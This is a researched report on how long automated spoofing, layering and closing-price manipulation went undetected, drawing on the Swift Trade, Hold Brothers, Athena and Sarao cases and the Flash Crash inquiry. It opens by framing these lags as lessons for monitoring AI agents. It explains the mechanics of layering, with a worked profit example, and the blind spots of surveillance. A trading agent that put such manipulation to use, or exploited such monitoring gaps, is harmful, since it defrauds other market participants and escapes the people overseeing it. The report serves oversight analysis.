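# How long automated market misconduct went undetected, and what that implies for monitoring AI agents

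## Spoofing, layering and the dates that measure a detection lag

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders to buy or sell that they intend to cancel before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering is spoofing with several false orders at successive prices on one side of the market. Traders have used computer programs for both since at least the mid-2000s, in shares and in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The legal scholar Mark found in *Spoofing and Layering* that these schemes often run for many years and involve thousands or even millions of false orders.

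Exchanges' own records contain spoofers' false orders, so it is worth measuring how long it takes anyone to act on them. An AI agent (an AI model that pursues a task through many actions in software, with little or no human approval of each step) can also leave a detailed record. The people responsible for the agent then face a similar difficulty, because someone has to find the misconduct in the record, decide that it is misconduct, and stop it. In the market cases, these steps often happened years apart.

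### The order book and one layering cycle

An order book is an exchange's live list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. A limit order is an offer to buy at or below a set price, or to sell at or above one. It stays in the book until it trades, it expires or its owner cancels it. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask.

Two features of the order book make layering possible. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes both in its lawsuit against the London trader Navinder Sarao, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015). First, buyers must take everything on offer at the lowest asking price before they can reach the next price up. Second, everyone can see the total quantity of orders at each of the ten best prices on either side, but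 not who placed them. Many traders and trading programs compare the two sides. If far more is for sale than buyers want, they expect the price to fall and trade accordingly.

In an invented futures contract, one point is worth $50 and prices move in increments of 0.25 points, called ticks, so each tick is worth $12.50. Other traders are offering to buy 1,600 contracts and to sell 1,600, with about 160 at each of the ten visible prices on each side. A trader who wants to buy cheaply takes the following steps.

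| Step | Best bid | Best ask | What the trader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.00 | 1,000.25 | Places four false sell orders of 400 contracts each, at 1,001.00, 1,001.25, 1,001.50 and 1,001.75 |
| 2 | 999.00 | 999.25 | Has moved the four orders down with the market, to 1,000.00, 1,000.25, 1,000.50 and 1,000.75 |
| 3 | 999.00 | 999.25 | Buys 100 contracts at 999.25 |
| 4 | 999.00 | 999.25 | Cancels all four false orders |
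| 5 | 1,000.00 | 1,000.25 | Sells the 100 contracts at 1,000.00 |

The false orders double the visible supply to 3,200 contracts, against bids for 1,600. Some traders withdraw their bids and others sell to the bids that remain, so the best prices fall by four ticks. The trader then buys at 999.25 from people who could have sold at 1,000.00 a minute earlier. When the trader cancels the false orders, the imbalance disappears, buyers return and the price recovers. The trader makes three ticks on 100 contracts, or 3 × $12.50 × 100 = $3,750 before fees, at the expense of the people who sold at the low price.

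The 1,600 false contracts were unlikely to trade, because a buyer would have had to buy all of the roughly 480 contracts offered at three lower prices before reaching even the lowest-priced of them. In a simpler spoof, without layers, the trader places one large false order on one side of the market and fills a small real order on the other.

A person could do all this by hand, but with difficulty. Keeping four orders at a safe distance while the market falls four ticks takes sixteen changes, and a trader who was too slow could sell 400 contracts by accident. A program makes the changes within milliseconds each time the price moves. It can also repeat the cycle all day, and thirty rounds of the invented example would bring in $112,500. The CFTC alleged that on the days it examined closely, Sarao's layering program changed each false order 161 times on average, while other traders changed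 their orders less than once. The victims' speed also helps the spoofer, because programs that react to a lopsided order book do so before any person has looked at it.

### Why a cancelled order proves little

Honest traders routinely cancel orders. *Spoofing*, a guide for lawyers (Stephens, Fardon and colleagues, 2019), points out that most orders in securities and commodities markets go unfilled and lists several lawful kinds of cancellation, including the "fill or kill" order, which lapses unless it trades at once. Sarao cancelled more than 99% of his large orders without a trade, whereas the CFTC put the share for other traders' orders of that size at just under 49%. His rate is suspicious, but the guide notes that statistics alone do not establish intent.

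The spoofing ban that Congress added to US futures law in 2010 covers bids and offers made with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", wording that the CFTC repeated in its guidance. The government must show that the trader had this intent when placing the order, because a trader who changes their mind even a second later may lawfully cancel.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US stockbrokers, adopted a rule in 2016 that describes layering purely by its outward steps. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-22* lists them: a party enters several limit orders on one side of the market, supply and demand change, the party trades on the other side, and it then cancels the original orders. The pattern must be frequent, but the rule does not expressly require intent. It also covers firms that merely give such a trader access to the market.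 A computer can search for this sequence, but proving that the trader meant to deceive usually requires further evidence, such as e-mails or instructions to a programmer, which takes time to collect.

### What the broker, the exchange and the regulator can see

The broker carries the trader's account and passes on the orders, so it knows the customer's name and has a full record of what that customer sent through it. CME Group's *Order Routing/Front-End Audit Trail Requirements* oblige a broker that guarantees a connection to the group's futures exchanges to keep every electronic message for at least five years and to produce the data on request. But a broker cannot see what the customer does through a competitor, and customers move between brokers. The CFTC listed four brokers in Sarao's case. A broker also earns fees from the trading it would have to question.

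The exchange sees far more than other traders, who see totals without names. *Oversight of Automated Trading at CME Group* (Payton, 2012), a presentation to a CFTC committee, described systems that tracked every order, change and cancellation to the millisecond. Each order was marked as automated or manual, and for about 75% of trading volume the exchange had a registered identity for the person or team operating the trading system. Any misconduct had to be found among what the presentation put at 250 to 300 million order messages a day.

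An exchange investigates and punishes misconduct itself. It also refers matters to the regulator, as Law360 reported of CME. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counted 846 notices for 2018 to 2024, and spoofing appeared in 204 of them, more than any other offence. But having the data did not guarantee a quick result. The CFTC (2014) told two CME Group exchanges that they must complete investigations within a year unless there were mitigating circumstances, and recommended that they spend less time on complaints and preliminary research before opening an investigation.

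The regulator can demand records from any broker or exchange under its authority and can bring a public case. Around 2010, however, the data it routinely saw was much less detailed than the records it could demand. In a budget document for 2011, the CFTC called its system of daily reports on large traders' positions the heart of its direct market surveillance. Such reports are well suited to detecting someone who is quietly buying up a market. But the trader in the invented cycle holds 100 contracts for a few minutes and ends the day with none, so an end-of-day report would show no position. CFTC staff also analysed orders and transactions, but the CFTC's *Industry Oversight* page, archived in 2008, described that work as shared with the exchanges.

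Detection is more complicated for shares because the same share trades on many exchanges, so a manipulator can place false orders on one and real orders on another. According to *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2016), published by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, FINRA was by then doing some surveillance for 18 exchanges and combining their data with its own.

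### Five dates and two intervals

Any of these bodies may notice something long before another acts on it, so a single figure for "how long it took" combines several delays. Five dates separate them, and the right-hand column gives those dates for an invented case.

| Date | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The earliest known date of the misconduct | March 2011: a trader begins layering |
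| First flag | The first recorded moment when someone other than the wrongdoer noticed a suspicious sign | September 2011: a rival complains to the exchange |
| Recognition | The moment when someone able to act concluded that the conduct was wrong | March 2013: an exchange investigator concludes that the orders were false |
| Stop | The date on which outside intervention ended the conduct | June 2014: the broker closes the account at the exchange's request |
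| Disclosure | The date of the public charge, fine or announcement | March 2016: the regulator announces a charge |

The detection lag is the time from onset to recognition, which was two years in this case. The response gap is the time from first flag to stop, which was two years and nine months. The two overlap because both include the eighteen months the exchange spent on the complaint before reaching a conclusion. If a trader gives up unprompted, the case has no stop date and therefore no response gap.

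The authorities took five years to charge this trader, but only about six months to notice the misconduct. The five-year total alone does not show how much of that time passed before anyone noticed. If nobody had suspected the trader until January 2016 and the broker had then closed the account within a week, the detection lag would have been almost the whole period and the response gap a few days. Better surveillance would then have been the obvious remedy. More alarms would have done nothing, however, if an analyst had identified the trader in the first month and the trader had carried on until the charge while lawyers prepared the case.

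Something close to that last case has happened repeatedly, if the exchanges' own account is right. In 2015 BATS, a US stock exchange, asked for the power to suspend offenders quickly (SEC, *BATS Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2015). BATS argued that it and other bodies had identified layering and spoofing in real time or nearly so, but that existing rules let the brokers responsible continue throughout the investigation and enforcement process. In two of its examples, the pattern came to light between 2007 and 2009, but the cases closed only in 2012. FINRA made a similar argument a year later. Both were asking for new powers, so they had a reason to present their surveillance as fast and the procedure as slow. Neither filing gives the date when anyone concluded that the trading was manipulative.

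### Why most lags have only bounds

The record typically omits the date when someone recognized the misconduct. A charge is dated and normally says when the misconduct began, and a complaint or letter of inquiry may surface later. But recognition happens inside an office, often gradually, as an analyst's suspicion becomes a finding that a superior will sign.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gabelli v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2013) gives the best account of why it is difficult to establish when an agency discovered a fraud. The SEC had sued in April 2008 over mutual fund conduct that ended in August 2002, and the law allowed five years to seek a penalty. The SEC argued that the five years should run from the day it discovered the fraud, or reasonably could have. The Court held unanimously that they run from the fraud itself, partly for practical reasons. An agency may have hundreds of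 employees, dozens of offices and several levels of leadership, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts as the government's. Several agencies may share responsibility for the same conduct. The government will also tend to claim legal privilege over its internal papers, as the SEC had done in this case.

The ruling makes detection delays harder to measure in two ways. The time limit runs regardless of when the government discovers the misconduct, so the government does not have to prove the discovery date in a penalty case and has little reason to publish it. The limit also gives officials a reason to leave out conduct more than five years old. Some criminal charges reach back further (ten years for wire fraud that affects a financial institution, as Stephens and colleagues noted), but the start date in a charging document may still be later than the true start, which would make the measured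 lag too short.

Even when the date of recognition is not public, the detection lag can still be limited to a range, because recognition cannot come before the first flag or after the disclosure. In the invented case, an outsider who did not know of the investigator's conclusion in March 2013 could tell only that the lag was between six months and five years. If the complaint were also secret, the lower limit would fall to zero. A letter from May 2013 in which the exchange accused the trader of spoofing would reduce the upper limit from five years to twenty-six months.

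## The first automated manipulation cases, 2006 to 2010

In four early cases, the public charge or fine came more than three and a half years after the first known misconduct. Two involved New York brokers, Trillium Brokerage Services and Hold Brothers. The third involved Swift Trade, a Canadian firm whose traders manipulated shares on the London Stock Exchange. The fourth involved Athena Capital Research, a New York high-frequency trading firm, meaning that its programs traded within fractions of a second. Only Athena is known to have manipulated prices with its own program. In the other three cases, people decided which false orders to place, and other firms' trading programs reacted to them.

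| Case | Onset | First flag | Recognition | Stop | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillium | 1 November 2006 | Probably by the end of 2007 | Unknown | Unknown (layering ended by 31 January 2007) | By 14 October 2010 |
| Swift Trade | 1 January 2007 | January 2007 | By 3 December 2007 | 4 January 2008 | 31 August 2011 |
| Hold Brothers | January 2009 or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (layering lasted until at least September 2010) | 25 September 2012 |
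| Athena | June 2009 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (manipulation ended in December 2009) | 16 October 2014 |

Trillium, Hold Brothers and Athena settled without admitting wrongdoing, so nobody had to testify about who noticed what and when. Swift Trade challenged its penalty, and witnesses at the June 2012 hearing gave the kind of dates that are missing from the other cases.

### Trillium

Nine Trillium traders layered orders for shares on NASDAQ and the New York Stock Exchange for three months. In *Trillium Brokerage Services, LLC*, a summary of the settlement with FINRA, Feldman counts more than 46,000 rounds of layering, or roughly 750 per trading day. The traders made a profit of just over $575,000, about $12.50 a round.

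FINRA fined the firm $1 million. It also suspended nine traders and two officers for six months to two years and fined them a total of $802,500, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra fines brokerage $1M over illicit trading strategy* (2010). It is unclear what exposed the scheme. FINRA's case number begins with 2007, which suggests that FINRA opened a file that year. If so, most of the nearly four-year delay came after someone had noticed the scheme.

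### Swift Trade

Swift Trade ran a network of more than 3,000 day traders in over 150 locations. The *Decision Notice* (2011) from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, describes how some of them traded during one minute of a January morning in 2007. They entered three buy orders totalling 60,000 shares in one company, worth about £500,000, and offered to sell 6,000. One second after the last buy order went in, the 6,000 shares sold at 826p, and the traders cancelled all the buy orders. They then entered four sell orders totalling 80,000 shares, bought 6,000 at 823p and cancelled the sell orders, making a gross profit of £180.

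Over the whole day, 19 traders in China and Canada placed 491 orders for 20,000 shares each in that company, and only three traded even in part. Across all shares, the FSA put Swift Trade's profits for the year at more than £1.75 million.

The traders placed bets on share prices with a broker, using contracts for difference. The broker's computer immediately entered a matching order for real shares on the exchange, and withdrew it if the trader cancelled the bet. The exchange could see that the orders came from Merrill Lynch, Swift Trade's first broker in London, but not which client was behind them.

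Firms on the losing side noticed almost at once. According to the Upper Tribunal's ruling on Swift Trade's appeal, *7722656 Canada Inc* (the company's later name), staff at the investment firm GSA Capital and the bank UBS saw odd price movements in January 2007. A GSA partner adjusted the firm's computer model to find the cause and concluded that someone was entering orders without expecting them to trade. GSA wrote to the FSA on 28 February, and UBS alerted both the FSA and the exchange in March.

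The exchange raised its concerns with Merrill Lynch that month. Swift Trade replied that its traders were simply reacting quickly to the market, and that it had introduced controls anyway. The FSA later found those controls ineffective. Merrill Lynch suspended Swift Trade's access at the end of May, restored it within days, and imposed its own limits on the number and size of orders and on how quickly traders could cancel them.

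The exchange's surveillance alerts show that Merrill Lynch's limits worked. These alerts are automatic warnings that activity matches a suspicious pattern and must be reviewed by a person or program. The exchange generated them later by running a new search program over its old records, which produced 3,991 alerts for activity through Merrill Lynch in May 2007 and only 78 for June.

Swift Trade then changed brokers. It signed contracts with Penson Financial Services on 18 June and began trading through it on 3 October, without mentioning the exchange's concerns or Merrill Lynch's limits. Alerts on its trading through Penson reached 15,737 in November. Other firms complained again, and the exchange resumed its questions, this time to Penson. On 3 December it issued a notice naming layering as a practice that could mislead the market. Swift Trade's trading had prompted the notice, so the exchange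 had presumably concluded by then that the conduct was wrong. That puts the detection lag at eleven months or less. Penson cut off Swift Trade's access at the exchange's request on 4 January 2008, which makes the response gap about a year.

Most of the suspicious trading took place during that gap. Of the 57,883 alerts from Swift Trade's two brokers, 40,014 relate to April 2007 or later, when the exchange was already asking questions. An alert is not proof of an offence, and some of Merrill Lynch's may relate to other clients, but 55% of the total came through Penson, whose only client at the time was Swift Trade. Limits that stayed in place when Swift Trade changed brokers could have prevented more than half of the suspicious trading, while noticing the pattern a few weeks sooner would have made little difference.

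The regulator took even longer. FSA investigators produced a preliminary report on 30 October 2009, more than two and a half years after GSA's letter. Swift Trade dissolved itself in December 2010, and the FSA decided on an £8 million penalty on 6 May 2011. Court attempts to stop publication kept the decision secret through the summer (The TRADE, *FSA reveals market abuse fine ahead of Swift Trade appeal*). The FSA published it on 31 August 2011, and the tribunal ruled in the FSA's favour on 23 January 2013 (FSA, 2013).

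### Hold Brothers

Hold Brothers connected day traders, many of them overseas, to US exchanges. Its principals also owned and funded Trade Alpha and Demostrate, the two customers whose traders did the layering. The broker's compliance staff therefore supervised traders whose profits went partly to the broker's owners.

NYSE Arca was one of the exchanges that punished the firm, and its *Hearing Board Decision 12-ARCA-9* (2012) describes a thirteen-second example from 23 March 2009. A Trade Alpha trader entered a false sell order in a thinly traded stock, which lowered the best ask from $10.63 to $10.61, and then bid $10.60. Another firm's trading program responded by selling the trader 100 shares at $10.60. The trader cancelled the false order and, eight seconds later, sold 100 shares to the same program at $10.62, for a gain of $2.

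Other attempts were much less subtle. In September 2009, traders entered 83 sell orders for 50,000 shares each in under half a minute, raising the quantity offered at the best ask from about 15,000 shares to more than 4 million. Mark cites SEC totals of over 325,000 layered transactions and more than eight million layered orders for the whole scheme.

The SEC (2012) dated the manipulation from at least January 2009 to September 2010. NYSE Arca reviewed trading up to the end of 2011 and found spoofing and layering throughout, so the SEC's end date may be too early. NYSE Arca also found that before February 2010 the firm had no adequate procedures for detecting layering.

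People inside Hold Brothers noticed the suspicious trading. The SEC found that the president and two other executives knew of several e-mails and other signs of manipulation, yet continued to give the traders money and access. FINRA found that compliance staff had repeatedly judged trading suspicious or manipulative. The staff did not pass these findings to the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering checks, and the firm never considered reporting the activity to the authorities.

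Recognition in the sense used here may therefore have come early, since compliance staff had the power to dismiss traders. But the regulators did not date the e-mails, the compliance findings or any question from an exchange, and they did not explain what first drew outside attention to the firm.

### Athena

Athena's scheme worked without false orders. At the end of each day, NASDAQ holds an auction that fills all the orders left for the close at a single price, near the last price in ordinary trading. When buyers wanted more shares at the close than sellers were offering, Athena offered to sell the missing shares in the auction and bought shares in ordinary trading to cover the sale. When sellers offered more shares than buyers wanted, it did the reverse.

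In a hypothetical example, Athena has offered to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. It buys 6,000 at $20.00 in the last few minutes. It then buys the other 4,000 in the final two seconds, at an average of $20.03, and pushes the market price up to $20.05. If the auction price is also $20.05, Athena makes 5 cents on each of the 6,000 shares and 2 cents on each of the 4,000, or $380 in all. Without the late buying, the price might have stayed at $20.00 and Athena would have made nothing.

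According to the SEC (2014), a program code-named Gravy made these last-second trades on almost every trading day from June to December 2009, in thousands of NASDAQ stocks. Athena used other programs, called Collars, to get its auction orders filled ahead of competitors' orders. More than 98% of Athena's orders were filled at least in part, so it could safely build up shares beforehand. Its trades made up over 70% of NASDAQ volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close.

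Athena's staff wrote about "owning the game" in internal e-mails. The firm paid a $1 million penalty in what the SEC called its first case of manipulation by high-frequency trading. The SEC did not say who noticed the trading or why it stopped.

### The law and surveillance before 2010

When the London Stock Exchange began asking questions in 2007, its rules already prohibited misleading conduct, and UK law prohibited orders that gave a false impression of supply or demand. But these rules described an effect on other people, and a computer searching an order book needs a sequence of events to look for. The exchange introduced its layering search only in May 2008, four months after Penson had cut off Swift Trade. The program looked for much the same sequence as the one in FINRA's 2016 rule. The data it needed had been in the exchange's records since January 2007.

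Staff who checked orders one at a time would have found little wrong. The UBS witness told the Upper Tribunal that no single order was too large, that orders away from the best price were normal and that many orders were short-lived. Only the combination was suspicious, and it took time to become visible. The Merrill Lynch manager who dealt with the exchange's inquiry at first assumed that Swift Trade had acted properly. Because there was no agreed description of layering, Swift Trade could also present its method as legitimate day trading by people who had learned to outwit algorithms.

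It is debatable how much delay the missing description caused. The FSA called the abuse difficult to spot even for the most sophisticated market users, but the UBS witness called it very obvious because it affected so many shares. UBS and GSA were already looking for unusual price movements, which cost them money. Unlike the exchange and the brokers, they did not have to decide whether an offence had taken place. The missing description therefore probably delayed recognition of the offence more than it delayed the first flag.

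US share markets had similarly general rules. FINRA relied on rules about commercial honour, deceptive devices and false quotations in the Trillium case, as Feldman records. The SEC charged Hold Brothers under a section of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Regulators could apply these provisions to layering, but surveillance staff had to work out for themselves what layering would look like in the data.

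In futures, the law was a more serious obstacle. As Mark explains, the Commodity Exchange Act did not define manipulation, and the courts required the CFTC to prove four things:

- the trader was able to influence prices;
- the trader specifically intended to do so;
- an artificial price existed; and
- the trader caused it.

A layered order may move the price by a few ticks for a few seconds. Prices jump constantly anyway, and there may be no reliable benchmark for what the price should have been. Between 1974 and 2009, the CFTC won a final judgment in only one contested futures manipulation case. Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010, and every civil spoofing case the CFTC had brought before then ended in a settlement. An analyst who found a suspicious pattern in those years had little reason to expect a successful prosecution.

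The law explains much less of the delay in Athena's case. Trading to move the closing price, known as marking the close, was a familiar form of manipulation, and the SEC charged it under the general anti-fraud provisions of the 1934 Act. Gravy's trades were real, so a search for cancelled orders would have missed them. But the exchange's records would have shown that, almost every day for six months, a small firm suddenly dominated the last seconds of trading in shares it otherwise barely traded. The SEC brought the charge nearly five years after the trading ended.

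## The Flash Crash investigation of 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within the next ten. The CFTC and the SEC investigated for almost five months, but their joint report identified no manipulation and did not mention that a trader, Navinder Sarao, had been layering orders that day. The CFTC charged him in April 2015 and said that he had contributed to the crash.

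### The crash minute by minute

The E-mini S&P 500 led the fall. It is a futures contract on an index of 500 large US companies and trades only on CME's electronic market. Its points and ticks are worth the same as those of the invented contract in the layering example.

Prices had drifted down since the morning because investors were worried about Greece's debts. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 1.5%. The times and prices below come from the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

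| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A large fund starts selling E-mini futures |
| 2:35 | Six accounts that usually both buy and sell in large amounts begin to cut back |
| 2:40 | The E-mini stands at 1,113, and the fall accelerates |
| 2:45:27 | The E-mini drops 12.75 points in half a second, to a low of 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75, and the price begins to recover |
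| 2:45 to 2:47 | The main share indices reach their lows |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, worth $41.78 at 2:00, trade at one cent |
| 2:51 | The fund finishes selling |
| 2:53 | The E-mini is back at 1,118 |
| 2:57:08 | Shares in Sotheby's, worth $32.15 at 2:00, trade at $100,000 |

In the half-second before the low, several traders sold 1,100 contracts between them. That is a small amount for this market, but so few bids remained that the gap between the best bid and the best ask widened from its usual one tick to 26. CME's system then calculated that any further fall would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. It stopped all trades for five seconds so that new orders could arrive. The same safeguard had paused trading in CME's share-index futures 28 times since 2007, mostly during the financial crisis of 2008.

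The fall spread to shares because many firms trade on small differences between the price of the futures and the prices of the underlying shares. When the E-mini became cheap, these firms bought it and sold shares or exchange-traded funds. Most shares fell roughly in line with the futures. About 86% of US-listed securities never traded more than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price.

In the remaining 14%, buyers almost disappeared. Market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell a share throughout the day, had to display prices even when they did not want to trade. Many used "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent or an offer at $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. On 6 May, automatic sell orders used up all the genuine bids and reached the stubs. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. About 70% of the securities that had fallen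 that far were exchange-traded funds.

### Assembling the data

The SEC and CFTC (2010) announced a joint review on the day of the crash. Five days later, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton demanded an immediate account of what had happened. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, Chilton (2010) wrote that "We don't know" was not an acceptable answer.

The staffs of the two agencies released their preliminary findings on 18 May, twelve days after the twenty-minute crash. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a list of the inquiry's publications, they released their final findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

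Much of this time went on shares. The SEC could easily obtain a record of every completed trade and of the best bid and ask on each exchange. But most orders are placed away from the best price and never trade, and no single record of those orders existed. The SEC had to collect them from several places:

- FINRA's system for orders in NASDAQ-listed shares;
- a New York Stock Exchange system that could take ten days to answer a request; and
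- the separate records of each exchange, which used their own file formats and their own names for the same items.

None of these sources showed which customer had placed an order, so the SEC had to ask the brokers, and two brokers might identify the same customer by different names. Staff also had to align the clocks of dozens of sources before they could tell which event came first. They expected to handle five to ten terabytes of data, including more than 17 million trades from 2:00 to 3:00 p.m. alone.

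The futures inquiry was far smaller. The E-mini traded on one exchange, with one order book and one clock. By 18 May, CFTC staff had received about 25 gigabytes of data, with more to come. They had also sent "special calls", which are compulsory requests for information, to more than 40 large traders.

On 11 May, five days after the crash, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, told Congress about a trader who had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51, and whose sales averaged 9% of the volume in that period. This was the fund that the September report focused on. The CFTC took another four and a half months to work out how the selling had spread and what had happened in shares.

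### A large sale and too few buyers

The joint report began with the fund's decision to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect against a fall in the value of its shares. At $50 a point and an index level of about 1,100, each contract represented about $55,000 of shares, and the whole sale about $4.1 billion. Only two single-day sales in the previous year had been at least as large. The same fund had made one of them, using manual trading and several programs that took price and time into account. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

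On 6 May the fund used a program that set its selling rate based only on trading volume. It aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and finished in about twenty minutes.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms try not to hold much for long, so they soon wanted to sell what they had bought. Much of it went to other high-frequency traders who also wanted to sell quickly. The report called this a "hot potato" effect. In the fourteen seconds before the low, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

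This passing back and forth led the fund's program to try to sell more, because the program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 60,000, the program tries to sell 5,400, even though no new buyers have appeared.

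Meanwhile, some traders withdrew. The six accounts in the timetable took part in about half of all E-mini trading at 2:30, counting each trade once for the buyer and once for the seller. Their share fell to 46% by the time of the pause and 41% by 3:00. Several other very active traders stopped trading between 2:42 and 2:45. The withdrawal was only partial, and academic work on CME's trading records suggests that high-frequency traders as a group did not change their behaviour. They had also kept their holdings near a target on the three previous days. On 6 May this made the fall worse, because they all reached their limits while a very large seller was still selling.

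The pause gave other buyers time to notice that prices were low. In the stock market, however, many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to start again. This is why some shares reached their most extreme prices after the E-mini had begun to recover.

The regulators did not put all the blame on the fund. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit" and also pointed to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the sale. But he added that the sale sent the markets into shock.

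### Early objections

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants rejected the idea that one fund's sale had caused the crash. It introduced one of the best-known critics of that explanation, Eric Hunsader, the founder of the market data firm Nanex. The press had by then identified the fund's manager as Waddell & Reed.

Nanex had published its own analysis of the crash in June. It focused on shares, and Nanex found delays in the New York Stock Exchange's price data and bursts of orders that traders cancelled almost at once. After the joint report came out, Nanex examined the fund's trades and argued that its program had mostly waited for buyers instead of selling to the best bid. If so, the fund had sold less aggressively than the report implied, and the high-frequency traders who bought from it and quickly resold contributed more to the crash.

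The regulators' own figures also raise a difficulty. For two periods, CFTC staff totaled the net sales (sales minus purchases) of the ten largest net sellers and the net purchases of the ten largest net buyers.

| Period | E-mini price | Ten largest net sellers | Ten largest net buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:45 p.m. | Falling | 72,186 contracts | 51,526 contracts |
| 2:46 to 3:00 p.m. | Mostly rising | 67,544 contracts | 49,180 contracts |

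The largest sellers sold almost as much during the recovery as during the fall. The fund kept selling for about five minutes after the price hit its low. Heavy selling may well have been necessary for the crash, but it alone cannot explain why the price fell in one 15-minute period and rose in the next.

The unfilled orders differed much more. Before 2:45, the order book contained far more offers to sell than to buy, and staff thought this imbalance had contributed to the crash. After the pause, it was roughly balanced. An imbalance can arise innocently when frightened buyers withdraw their bids, but a layering trader also tries to create one. To tell the two apart, the staff would have had to find out who placed the sell orders and what happened to them.

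Hunsader has since said that Nanex's staff saw the suspicious futures orders that summer. This is plausible, because large blocks of orders moving with the market would have shown up in the public order totals. If he is right, a private firm saw the layering before the joint report appeared. But his statement is a later recollection, which is weaker evidence of when the layering was first flagged than a dated letter or chart would be.

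### Why the report named no manipulation

The regulators may have missed the misconduct because they lacked the data, because they had it but looked mainly at completed trades, or because they were looking for the cause of a crash and never searched for wrongdoing. There is little evidence in the documents from 2010 that they lacked data, at least in futures. The documents suggest that the main reason was the aim of the inquiry, and that this aim led staff to study completed trades.

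Poor data slowed the work on shares. If a trader had layered orders in shares across several exchanges that day, SEC staff would have struggled to find them by September. But Sarao traded E-minis, and CFTC and SEC staff wrote in May that they had already analysed the transactions and the order book for that contract. They could measure how many contracts were on offer at each price, and CME's records included a code for the person who had entered each order.

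The trade registers the CFTC received from the exchange did not show who owned or controlled each account. Staff had to spend time connecting accounts to people, and were considering a rule to require the information. Even so, they had singled out one fund among thousands of accounts within five days, so the missing information can hardly have prevented them from examining a large source of sell orders over five months.

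There is better evidence that the regulators concentrated on completed trades. Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC who worked on the joint report, told Bloomberg in 2015 that they had based their study of these futures primarily on completed transactions. Such data would not include the thousands of orders that Sarao allegedly placed and cancelled.

For the preliminary findings, staff chose which traders to study by ranking accounts by net volume and by gross volume (purchases plus sales), both of which count only trades. The trader in the invented layering cycle would have a net volume of zero and a gross volume of 200, and neither figure would include the 1,600 false contracts. Ranking accounts by the quantity of large orders cancelled would have put the same trader near the top.

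CFTC staff did look at some orders by account, and noticed that one of the ten most active accounts had entered only sell orders, which matches their description of the fund. But they had selected those ten accounts by their trades. For the order book as a whole, they added everyone's orders together and used the total to measure how easy it was to trade. This treated every order as genuine, so a large false sell order would have counted as extra supply.

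These choices make sense if the aim was to explain a fall in prices. Prices fall when people sell at lower prices, so an economist would start with the largest sellers. The public statements consistently describe this aim. On 7 May the SEC (2010) promised to determine "the cause and contributing factors". The preliminary report was written for an advisory committee whose task was to recommend changes to market structure, the rules and systems by which markets operate. CFTC staff gave mistaken orders, cyber attacks and serious system failures as examples of possible causes they had checked, and they found no evidence of any of them.

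The preliminary report mentioned one form of manipulative trading, "momentum ignition", in which a trader tries to start a rapid price move and profit from it. But this came in a discussion of whether the SEC needed new rules for shares, and the staff said it was too early to know whether short-term trading strategies had played any role. There is no sign that the staff looked for layering in E-mini orders.

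James Moser, a finance professor, was more direct in the same Bloomberg story, saying that spoofing was not even part of the CFTC's analysis of the crash. Themis Trading, a stockbroker that had long criticized high-frequency trading, drew attention to his statement. Moser and Kirilenko were both speaking after the charge against Sarao had embarrassed the regulators, when it was less awkward to say that investigators had not looked for spoofing than that they had looked and missed it. But the 2010 documents, written years before the charge, also suggest that investigators did not look for it.

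It was a mistake to treat the two questions as separate, because a manipulator can be one of the causes of a crash. *Lessons from the "Flash Crash" regulatory fiasco* (2015), on the blog Mathematical Investor, argued that spoofers deliberately exploit the way selling by fast traders snowballs. The joint report had described this kind of snowballing, so its explanation could be largely correct about the fund and the fast traders and still omit someone who was adding to the selling pressure. Once a $4.1 billion sale had accounted for the imbalance, there was also much less reason to keep looking, and few people would have asked whether some of the other sell orders were false.

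The joint report may also have omitted layering for legal reasons. US futures law generally forbids the CFTC to reveal information about individual traders, and the preliminary report cited this rule when it described the fund without naming it. If enforcement staff had suspected someone of layering in 2010, they would have investigated confidentially, and the economists might not have known or been allowed to mention it. The joint report therefore does not establish when regulators first recognized the layering. It shows only that the people who publicly explained the crash either had not identified layering as part of it or could not say so.

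## Navinder Sarao: questioned from 2009, charged in 2015

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures alone from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. CME first contacted him about cancelled orders in March 2009. Over the next five years his broker, a German exchange and a UK regulator also questioned him. He continued layering until at least the spring of 2014, and British police arrested him in April 2015 at the request of the United States.

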